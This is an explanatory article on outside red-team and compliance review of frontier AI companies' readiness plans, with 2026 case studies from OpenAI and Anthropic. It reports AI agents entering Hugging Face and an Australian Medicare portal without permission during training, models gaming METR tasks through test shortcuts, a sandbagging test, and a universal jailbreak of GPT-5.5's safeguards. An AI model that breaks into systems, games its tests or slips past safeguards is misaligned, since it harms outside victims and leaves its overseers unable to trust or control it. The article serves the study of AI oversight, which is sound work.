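# External red-team assessment of an AI company's readiness for advanced AI: what it covers and who should conduct it

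## What an external red-team review of a company's readiness is

In an external red-team review of readiness (a "readiness review"), outsiders examine an AI company to find out how its plans for much more capable AI systems would fail. The companies concerned are the "frontier" developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train the most capable general-purpose systems, and their stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Reviewers want to know whether such a company could carry out its own plans when it mattered. Would its staff notice a dangerous change in a system? Does somebody have the authority to stop the work, and would that person use it? Could a thief copy the system first? Who outside the company would hear about it, and how soon?

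Most outside testing so far has examined trained models rather than the companies that run them. A model may refuse every dangerous request from testers while the company has nobody on duty at night with permission to shut it down. There is no settled standard for examining a company's readiness, and people in the field use the terms loosely, so they need some care.

### What a readiness plan contains

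A readiness review starts from the company's readiness plan, its written account of what it will do as its AI systems become more capable, including in an emergency. Companies have published little of this kind, so the fuller lists of what a plan should contain come from outsiders. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked companies' safety practices, published *What AI companies should do*, a self-described rough draft. Another list is in a 2025 post on the AI Futures blog, from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading American company has perhaps weeks to decide whether to hand its computing power to a research system it does not understand. The group argues for planning early because in such a situation decisions will come fast and security may keep outside experts out of the building. It also argues that executives are likely to write fairer rules now, while they do not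 yet know which rules would favour them.

A plan starts with warning signs. The AI Futures blog post says a company should work out in advance which risks its systems might create, how staff would recognize them, and what evidence staff would need before trusting a model with large amounts of computing power. AI Lab Watch recommends deciding beforehand how to respond to each sign, which people can agree to whether or not they expect the signs to appear.

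Somebody must then have the power to act. The AI Futures blog argues against leaving that power to the chief executive or the shareholders, because a company on the verge of AGI would be worth so much that both would have a strong financial reason not to pause. At a minimum, the company needs a safety officer whom it must consult before a risky deployment. AI Lab Watch adds that the company should plan what its staff would do during a pause, so that pausing costs less.

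Security means, above all, protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the system. AI Lab Watch asks that a company be able to switch on the strictest possible security quickly, for instance within three months, rather than have it in place straight away. It suggests that spending $10 billion at the start and $10 billion a year afterwards, along with a 75% slowdown in research, would be tolerable. A red team can test whether figures like these are realistic. Rebuilding a data centre, for example, is physical work that AI can do little to speed up, so a company that counts on three months may have needed to start long before.

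The plan also has to cover internal deployment, which is a company's own use of its AI systems, including unreleased ones. AI Lab Watch suggests that much of the danger may come from this use, since a system that does AI research needs access to computing power and model weights and could use both for its own ends. The proposed safeguards include monitoring and "control evaluations", in which testers assume that the model is scheming (behaving well while covertly undermining safety measures to gain power) and measure whether the precautions would still work. If staff catch a model scheming, they should tell everyone, then either pause deployment or switch off the riskier uses and audit suspicious output more readily.

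The first rule in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is that the response must match the severity of the incident. Its tools for a single organisation include automated kill switches, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), limits on how fast a system can act on its own, and points at which a human must give approval. For the most serious class of incident, it lists network shutdowns, denial of computing infrastructure and a coordinated international response, which are mostly beyond any one company's power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a blueprint for a single central project rather than a company, adds that theft of the model weights and attempts by insiders to seize power deserve their own response plans.

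The plan should also cover notifying the government, for the same reason. The AI Futures blog post recommends that officials track a company's internal capabilities and security all along. A company that waits until it has a superhuman research system to tell the government should not expect competent help.

### Plans and safety frameworks

A readiness plan is different from a safety framework, which is a company's published policy tying levels of AI capability or risk to required safeguards and decisions. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In a typical framework, according to the AI Futures blog, the company names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and promises certain precautions once a model crosses it. The company generally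 also gives conditions under which it would stop building or releasing more powerful models.

A framework lets staff work out whether they may train or release a given model, but not what the company should do in the months after it has built AGI. For that, AI Lab Watch wants companies to have a "playbook" in addition to threshold commitments, a plan that also covers what happens if its assumptions fail. In rough outline, the plan it favours, which it credits largely to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is for the company to spend the five to ten years after AGI arrives building AI that can outdo top human scientists and is trustworthy enough for people to defer to its judgement. To get that time, the company tells the US government what it has and persuades it to stop anyone from building vastly more capable AI in the meantime. Nearly every step is uncertain, especially persuading the government,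 so a red team would probably start there, and it would need more than a list of capability thresholds to assess the plan.

A document's title does not show which kind it is. Magic, a developer of AI for programming, called its framework an "AGI Readiness Policy", and METR counts it among the twelve. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, draws on the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It includes Google DeepMind's commitment that, when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council will review and approve "the response plan". A readiness reviewer would ask to read that plan, whereas an assessor checking compliance would ask whether the council met.

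Outside graders have had trouble finding such plans. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), no company scored above D for existential safety planning, although companies claimed they would reach AGI within the decade. One reviewer wrote that none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". That November, the institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) recorded no explicit strategy at OpenAI for keeping AGI aligned (pursuing the goals its developers intend) or under control. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still grades safety frameworks and existential safety as separate domains. These graders rely on public documents and companies' survey answers, so they can't give credit for a plan that a company doesn't disclose, and they can learn little about whether a plan would work.

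### From war games to model testing

The term "red team" is older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the American military's formal use of the term to the 1960s at the latest. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares military red teams with the Devil's Advocate, whose task was to find flaws in the case for a candidate for sainthood.

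Intelligence failures widened red teaming beyond break-ins to include testing what planners believed. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to challenge prevailing assumptions. In the United States, a centre at Fort Leavenworth later taught officers to bring contrary views into planning.

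Majumdar and colleagues date red teaming's move into computer security to the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators play attackers against classified systems. Security teams later also tested the locks on buildings and used fake emails and impersonation to see what staff would give away. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) still described a red team as attacking "the systems and practices of the organization".

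In AI, red teaming narrowed to testing particular models and systems. OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign as a test of a particular model, system or issue. Red teamers get instructions, access to some version of the model, and usually a set format for recording prompts, outputs and a risk rating. Government texts had a similar focus. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, reproduced in part in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), tie outside red-teaming to major public releases of new models. A US executive order of the same year defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities "in an AI system". OpenAI's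 later *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes red teaming more narrowly still, as work that "aims to stress test specific safeguards".

Majumdar and colleagues argue that testing a finished product misses the early criticism of plans and assumptions that red-teaming was meant to provide. They want red teams to examine both the model and the whole course of development, from first idea to retirement. But even the wider examination follows a product through its life, so it would not cover a company's emergency plan. A readiness review does cover such plans, which makes it closer to the original military practice.

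Testers had a good reason to drift towards models. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has a transcript as evidence, and engineers can try the same prompt again after a fix. There is no comparable evidence for a tester's opinion that a board would take two days to make a decision. Anyone who wants red teams to attack plans has to address this problem, and it largely determines the choice between reading documents, interviewing staff and staging an emergency.

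### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit

An outside red team also differs from an outside auditor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks on the use of external auditors because the company promised outside red teams for its models but did not specify that they would have an auditor's independence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. An assessment, as the paper uses the term, involves either or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that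 its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. The paper's definition of frontier AI auditing also requires the auditors to be third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information.

Suppose a company's plan states that the engineer on duty can cut a misbehaving system off from all computing power within an hour. An assessor, meaning any outside person or body that examines a company, verifies the claim by finding out whether it is true. Evaluation would be broader, covering how long the cut-off takes under difficult conditions and what else breaks. An auditor could vouch that the cut-off takes no more than an hour, but would need a standard to judge whether that is fast enough.

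By these definitions, a readiness review is an assessment. It could also be an audit if the reviewers worked systematically and ended by giving assurance, but a red team usually aims instead to find a way the plan fails, and finding one important flaw can justify the exercise. A red team that finds nothing has shown little unless readers know how hard it looked and what it could see. Brundage and colleagues want to use four "AI Assurance Levels" to grade this sort of uncertainty.

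### Early calls, and the missing proposal

By 2023, most experts in one survey supported outside examination of AI companies as well as their models. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports the responses of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, out of 92 invited, to fifty statements about what the companies should do. Third-party model audits and red teaming each had 98% agreement. A smaller majority supported third-party governance audits, which examine how a company runs itself, and at most 13.2% disagreed with them.

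These numbers somewhat overstate support for the idea. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts for their knowledge rather than at random, and they suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement. It is easier to agree that somebody should audit governance than to agree on which board minutes the auditor may read.

The best-known judgement of AI companies' readiness came from Miles Brundage, who left his post as OpenAI's Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. By readiness he meant, roughly, the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and to good effect. People who repeat the line tend to omit that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial,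 and that he distinguished being unready at that moment from being off track to be ready in time. He had told executives and the board what he thought the gaps were, but the post does not list them, so outsiders could not check his judgement. An external review would be meant to solve roughly this problem.

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team at the same time and moved its staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, later argued that models were becoming so capable that it was irresponsible to act without a clear plan, and that the plans sketched publicly so far were insufficient for the stakes. Brundage, whose team had started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, later founded a nonprofit institute that campaigns for independent audits. He told Fortune that companies "kind of write their own rules" (*Former OpenAI policy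 chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026).

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a yearly external red-team review of readiness plans. The closest is a scheme from Brundage and colleagues that combines periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The scheme is a programme of audits and has no red team whose main job is to break the plan. AI Lab Watch proposes that companies show their risk assessments and deployment plans to outside auditors, who would publish summaries, but these audits would focus on each planned deployment. The idea of a readiness review therefore draws on several practices, which differ on what outsiders should examine.

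The narrowest view is that external reviewers should test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. A second view is that they should conduct a compliance review, checking whether the company follows its own safety framework or the law. A third is that they should conduct an organisation-level audit, examining systems, security, staff, governance and decisions together, with access to non-public information. The last is that they should watch how the company performs in a rehearsed emergency, which staff either talk through or act out on real systems.

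## Testing the model: what it shows and what it leaves out

A company needs a readiness plan because its models may become dangerous, which is a good reason for outsiders to test the models first. The plan also depends on measurements of what the models can do. If staff underestimate how well a new model can hack and wrongly place it below the threshold in the company's safety framework, the stricter precautions won't start, however carefully people have rehearsed them.

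Model tests also produce firmer evidence than interviews with a board, and a second team can check it. If two groups give the same model the same tasks and get different scores, they can look for the reason.

Many outside assessors specialize in testing models. METR measures how long a task AI systems can finish on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming. The nonprofit SecureBio tests what models know about biology. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests hacking ability, among other things. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment at the end of 2025, they found that it concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, on what they tend to do, with comparatively little attention to governance or safety culture. A defender of model testing could argue that assessors are right to focus on what they are skilled at, because such experts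 are scarce and reading board minutes would take them away from work they do well for work that hardly anybody has tried.

### Three jobs for an outside tester

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups outside assessments by what they do for the developer. Its report describes what its members do and doesn't set a standard.

In "confirmation", assessors check the company's own testing. They may rerun some tests, usually those whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. Or they may review the method and ask, for example, whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. OpenAI chose a method review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. Staff had retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment. *Strengthening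 our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company instead spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with assessors, changed the procedure in response to their comments, and gave reasons for the recommendations it turned down.

"Robustness" work is more independent because the assessors bring their own methods. It includes adversarial testing, in which they try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. This is what most people in AI mean by red teaming. The assessors need more time with the model, and sometimes a version with little safety training. The third function, "supplementation", is closer to consultancy. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company's staff to use, without judging any of the company's claims.

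One form of confirmation, the "holistic review", comes fairly close to a readiness review. Assessors follow the company's whole argument, from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. But they work from documents, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that documents show what the designers intended and little about how things perform under stress. The Forum's report excludes broader auditing and legal compliance. It also says that outside assessment can't replace a company's internal safety processes and governance, so even the industry's own account doesn't treat model testing as a check on whether those work.

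### From a claim to a score

An outside evaluation starts with a claim to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) distinguishes claims about whether a model can do something at all, whether its safeguards withstand a certain attack, and how it compares with another model under equal conditions. The set-up depends on the claim. A fair comparison holds the tasks and the budget constant, while a test of the most a model can do should give it all the help that a capable user would.

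The tester and the company then agree on access. Outsiders who work with OpenAI sign a non-disclosure agreement and get secure access to an early version of the model. Those who test its hacking or biology abilities have used it with and without its safeguards, because they learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer. Some also read the model's written reasoning.

Time is harder to get. Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to an evaluator in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and reduced the scope, but ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

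Next, the testers choose or build a "harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and retry when something fails. This choice can determine the result. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the important parts of its earlier work. The budget of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) also matters. When UK AISI raised it from 10 million to 100 million on one set of hacking exercises, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, so a company that bases its precautions on it should leave some margin.

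The testers run the tasks, score each attempt and, where they can, work out what a success costs. A model that succeeds one time in fifty may still be dangerous if fifty attempts are cheap. The testers then have to read what the model did. For example, METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can finish at a set success rate. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the test, and the estimate fell to about six hours when METR stopped counting them.

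Scores can also mislead if a model refused some tasks, if its training data contained the answers, or if a task was impossible. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by setting up a situation in which high scores might block the model's deployment. The model still answered correctly. However, in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that this was an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. OpenAI publishes both results and recommends caution in treating the correct answers as reassuring.

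When testing ends, the testers report to the company, which may change its safeguards, ask for another round of testing, and decide whether to release the model.

Even people who do this work disagree about how much a careful result means outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. But he also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they aren't doing so to serve a long-term goal. That would be important to know, and examining a company's management could not have established it.

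### The fix that UK AISI could not check

UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 found a weakness that no interview with OpenAI's safety staff would have revealed. The institute rated the model the most capable yet on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI was about to release a version to the public, relying on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from anyone it had not vetted. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a single pattern of attack that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI confirms that the jailbreak worked across the malicious queries it had supplied for the test.

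OpenAI then said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-team campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But UK AISI, whose experts had found the problem, could not properly test the final configuration, so they could not say whether OpenAI had fixed it. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, grants that the new safeguards may be sound and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts, but he objects that the public had only the company's word that the problem was fixed.

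More model testing would have shown whether the fix worked, but not why OpenAI launched before the institute had checked it. That was a management decision, and to assess it an outsider would have to find out who made it, whether anyone had the power to hold the release for another week, and whether anyone asked for that.

### Abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when assessors draw a wrong conclusion about a whole, such as a company, because they treated a part or a simplified version of it as enough to judge by. The finding about the part may still be correct. The researchers describe four ways in which assessors make this error.

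GPT-5.5 comes close to configuration drift, where assessors examine one arrangement of filters, tools and instructions but the company runs another. A looser filter or a new tool can change the risk considerably even if the underlying model stays the same.

Assessors may also correctly find that a company's best-known product is under good control but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. A frontier company has many other systems, including research models, previews for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets. Company policy can encourage this oversight. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors access to models it intends to release, and it provides deeper access when it thinks an evaluation needs it.

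A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still contribute to harm when other software splits the work into many steps and lets it use tools. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but its own secrets poorly. Anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without the safeguards that the testers examined. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have lost AI research secrets to theft, and they suspect there have been more cases.

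They think the error is common because it is easy to audit whatever is easiest to read, often without meaning to, and a table of scores is among the easiest evidence to read. They conclude that each finding needs to be understood in the context of the rest of the company, not that outsiders should stop testing parts.

### How long OpenAI took to react in 2026

That context includes how quickly people react when something goes wrong. The known dates from OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 are enough to measure this. In the two main cases, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during OpenAI's training or testing.

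The first to become public involved Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. Hugging Face had therefore announced the attack before OpenAI knew that it was the source. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour.

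On 18 August, 29 days after that finding, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) aimed at deployment. OpenAI may have decided to pause well before the announcement, so it took at most 29 days to stop.

The other victim took much longer to find out. An agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June US time (19 June in Australia). OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing earlier training and test runs because of the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August. OpenAI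 told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

By Australian dates, the breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and at least 29 more passed before OpenAI told the victim, for a total of 83. Press reports usually give 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, because they count from the American date.

OpenAI sent its message to a public mailbox for reporting security problems. Agency staff checked the mailbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that the investigation would also cover why government systems had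 missed the breach. A readiness plan that ends with "notify the government" depends partly on how quickly the government reads its messages, though the slow mailbox accounts for only a small part of the delay in this case.

OpenAI said it had spent the month between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Even so, its email of 10 September contained at least one statement it later had to revise, which was that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI's later account, reported in Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model accessed.

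Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a more useful explanation to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He conceded that the company should have given notice before it understood everything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Sending the email counts in the company's favour, but it also shows that Australia was relying on OpenAI to disclose the breach.

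OpenAI could report quickly when it chose to. On 3 August, UK AISI told the company that models from OpenAI and another developer had exceeded the limits of one of the institute's tests. OpenAI (2026) published an account the next day, promising clearer procedures for notification and escalation in outside testing. By 12 August at the latest, its security team had the Medicare case on file.

The same account also shows how long testers took to respond to incidents. UK AISI's monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days into the evaluation, and staff contained it within about an hour, but they took another six days to tell OpenAI. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, reported a separate incident on 29 July, after a mistake in its set-up had given models access to the internet.

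### Which delays a model test could have revealed

A model test could well have revealed the agents' conduct. Outside testers who gave the agents similar tasks and an internet connection might have seen them overstep, much as UK AISI did in July. But the testers would have needed access to the right system. Information Age describes the Medicare agent as an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and outsiders see such systems only if the company allows it.

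The delays had other causes. Whether OpenAI took nine days or nine hours to connect itself with the attack on Hugging Face depended on who was watching the agents and what they could see. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, although OpenAI already had the records in which it eventually found the evidence. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of such records, and it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age. The last 29 days of delay resulted from a choice about whom to tell and when. Testers could have missed all of this if they had only run the model, but they might have learned most of it in an afternoon by asking who would know by morning if an agent broke into a government website that night, and whom that person would call.

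Model testing may shorten the delay indirectly, because a company that learns from a test that its agents overstep has a reason to install alarms. Discovering one incident did lead OpenAI to look for others. But an attack on a real company prompted that search, rather than a test, and after the search turned up the Medicare breach, OpenAI said nothing for at least four weeks. Better knowledge of the agents didn't make anyone at OpenAI responsible for notifying the Australian government.

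OpenAI's later changes support the same conclusion. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, and notifies those affected even before it fully understands what happened. According to KBC, he said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to a further incident within 48 hours. If that is right, the company cut its notification time from months to two days largely by changing its monitoring and notification practices. This is a single case reported by the company itself, and an outside reviewer would want to see the logs.

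The table sets tests of models beside tests of the organisation, with examples from 2026.

| | Model test | Organisation test |
|---|---|---|
| **Object** | A particular model or system, with a stated set of safeguards | Staff, monitoring, authority to decide, security, and contacts outside the company |
| **Evidence** | Scores, transcripts, repeated attempts, the model's written reasoning | Logs and alerts, internal messages, interviews, records of decisions, timings from real or rehearsed incidents |
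| **Typical finding** | Experts can get past GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours' work | OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach that it had already documented |
| **Who must fix it** | Researchers and engineers, who can then rerun the test | Executives, the board and the heads of security, who have to change duties, budgets or rules |

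## Checking a company against its own safety framework

In a compliance review, outsiders compare what a company did with what it had promised. Such a review can settle, for example, whether OpenAI broke a promise by taking so long to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. The staff who carry out a framework know whether they are following it, but customers, governments, rival companies, most of the company's directors and most employees in other teams don't. A compliance review would tell them. Assessing whether the framework is good enough to keep the risks down would require a separate review, which the paper calls an "adequacy review". The paper avoids the word "audit" because audits tend to be more formal, to concern legal duties and to give more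 assurance.

### Benefits and costs

People follow rules better when they expect somebody to check. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other industries in which employees improved their work ahead of an audit, and they note that staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. An outside review also gives the board an account that doesn't come from the managers it oversees. OpenAI and Meta define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released, so proof that a rival is keeping its promises could reduce the pressure to rush. Most of this evidence comes from accounting and similar fields, so applying it to AI companies is a reasonable guess.

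Reviewers are a security risk because they learn how the company protects its secrets. One study counted 247 security incidents at public companies through third parties between 2000 and 2020. In the best-known case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. Companies can lower the risk by vetting reviewers, supervising the rooms where they read documents, and logging every file they open. These precautions make a review more expensive, and it already requires fees, lawyers and a lot of senior managers' time.

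A review can also reach the wrong answer. Reviewers who want the company's business next year have a reason to be lenient. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements, or own shares that would lose value if a bad finding delayed a release. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and reviewers who sell the company nothing else.

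### Six choices

A company that commissions a review has to decide who will do it, what the reviewers may see, how they will judge compliance, what to publish, what happens if the company fails the review, and when to do it. Homewood and colleagues give three possible answers to each question.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | One of the "Big Four" accounting firms | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
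| **Information** | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| **Method** | Grade the framework's promises as worded | Turn the main promises into a short list of controls | Turn the promises into a detailed list of controls |
| **Disclosure** | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and send a summary to selected outsiders | Publish the summary and send selected outsiders the details |
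| **After a failure** | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until a wider set of key areas comply |
| **Timing** | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The most important choice in a readiness review is which information to use. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, show the steps it has taken to do so. Operational sources, such as staff interviews, urgent message threads and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a piece of work from start to finish, show what people do in practice. Technical sources include system logs, monitoring dashboards and the reviewer's own tests, such as run-throughs of the company's incident response.

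A minimalist review of OpenAI would probably have missed the Medicare delay. The organisation chart might well have named somebody responsible for reporting incidents, but the evidence that nobody outside had heard for a month would have been in messages and tickets, which a minimalist reviewer doesn't see. Homewood and colleagues concede that structural sources alone give little assurance and cannot show how practice has drifted from policy. They still think a leading company could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version as its first review, and could move towards the comprehensive one as the industry matures.

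Many promises are too vague to check as they stand. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its safety case (its argument that a model is safe) to remain accurate after release. To make this checkable, the company lists "controls", which are specific things that must be in place. For instance, two named people monitor the safety case, the engineer on call has instructions for escalating an incident, and staff review possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls and notes any that are missing. A more elaborate method grades each process on a five-step maturity scale, but they think this probably goes further than a compliance review needs to.

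They see drawbacks in every review schedule. If reviews are yearly, staff can tidy up just before each one. With a review before each major release, any tidying does some good because it happens when the risk is highest, but the company will resist anything that could delay the release. Reviews give the least assurance when the company chooses the timing, since it can wait until things look good.

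### Testing one promise

Some commitments can be checked just by comparing dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publish Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. Each report must cover the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a report on 14 August 2026 that covered the period to 15 July. That gap is exactly 30 days, the maximum allowed, so Anthropic kept this commitment.

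A promise about internal deployment is harder to check, and it matters more for readiness because it concerns systems outsiders can't use. Under section 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model it uses internally meets two conditions. The model must have the potential to pose risks from high-stakes misalignment (roughly, sabotage by the AI system itself) or automated research, and these risks must significantly exceed those of every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly.

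A reviewer would begin by listing every model in use inside the company and when each went into use. The list should come from system logs, since the people who write the risk analyses may not know about every model. For each one, the reviewer would then need the internal risk assessment, the record of who decided whether it met the two conditions and when, and the date of any publication.

If the record shows a determination on 1 March and a published analysis on 25 March, Anthropic kept its promise for that model. Publication on 15 April would have broken it, because the clause allows 30 days from the determination. Compliance is harder to judge if nobody has made a formal determination. Suppose a model has been in use since January, and by February engineers are writing to each other that it is far better at evading monitoring than anything the public can use. The clause sets no deadline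 for making a determination, so on a literal reading Anthropic would be in compliance indefinitely. A reviewer who can only answer "yes" or "no" would have to pass it, so it is more useful to report how long each model was in use before somebody made the determination.

Anthropic began using its Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and published an analysis of the risks on 7 April, 42 days later. The company judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for its earlier models. Whether the analysis was late depends on whether "higher" meant "significant" under the wording then in force and, if so, on when someone at Anthropic reached that conclusion. The public documents don't give a date. In May, Anthropic revised its rules on publishing analyses of individual models, but the rules still set no deadline for making that determination.

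The policy includes one firmer test. For the regular Risk Reports, any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as posing such risks. The reviewer could check logs of computing jobs to see whether a model was doing such research, regardless of what, if anything, staff had decided about the model.

The same August report raised a problem with another clause. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological weapons filters. Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain protections that include such filters, but it also allows exemptions for trusted users. A reviewer would have to establish which version of the policy applied in each month, whether anyone had approved an exemption for the contractors, and how the company had vetted them. Anthropic disclosed the matter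 itself, which counts in its favour.

### Anthropic's yearly review

Anthropic has promised in its policy to commission outsiders about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". On that wording, the reviewer would check whether the right people approved a Risk Report and whether it came out on time, but not whether its conclusions were right.

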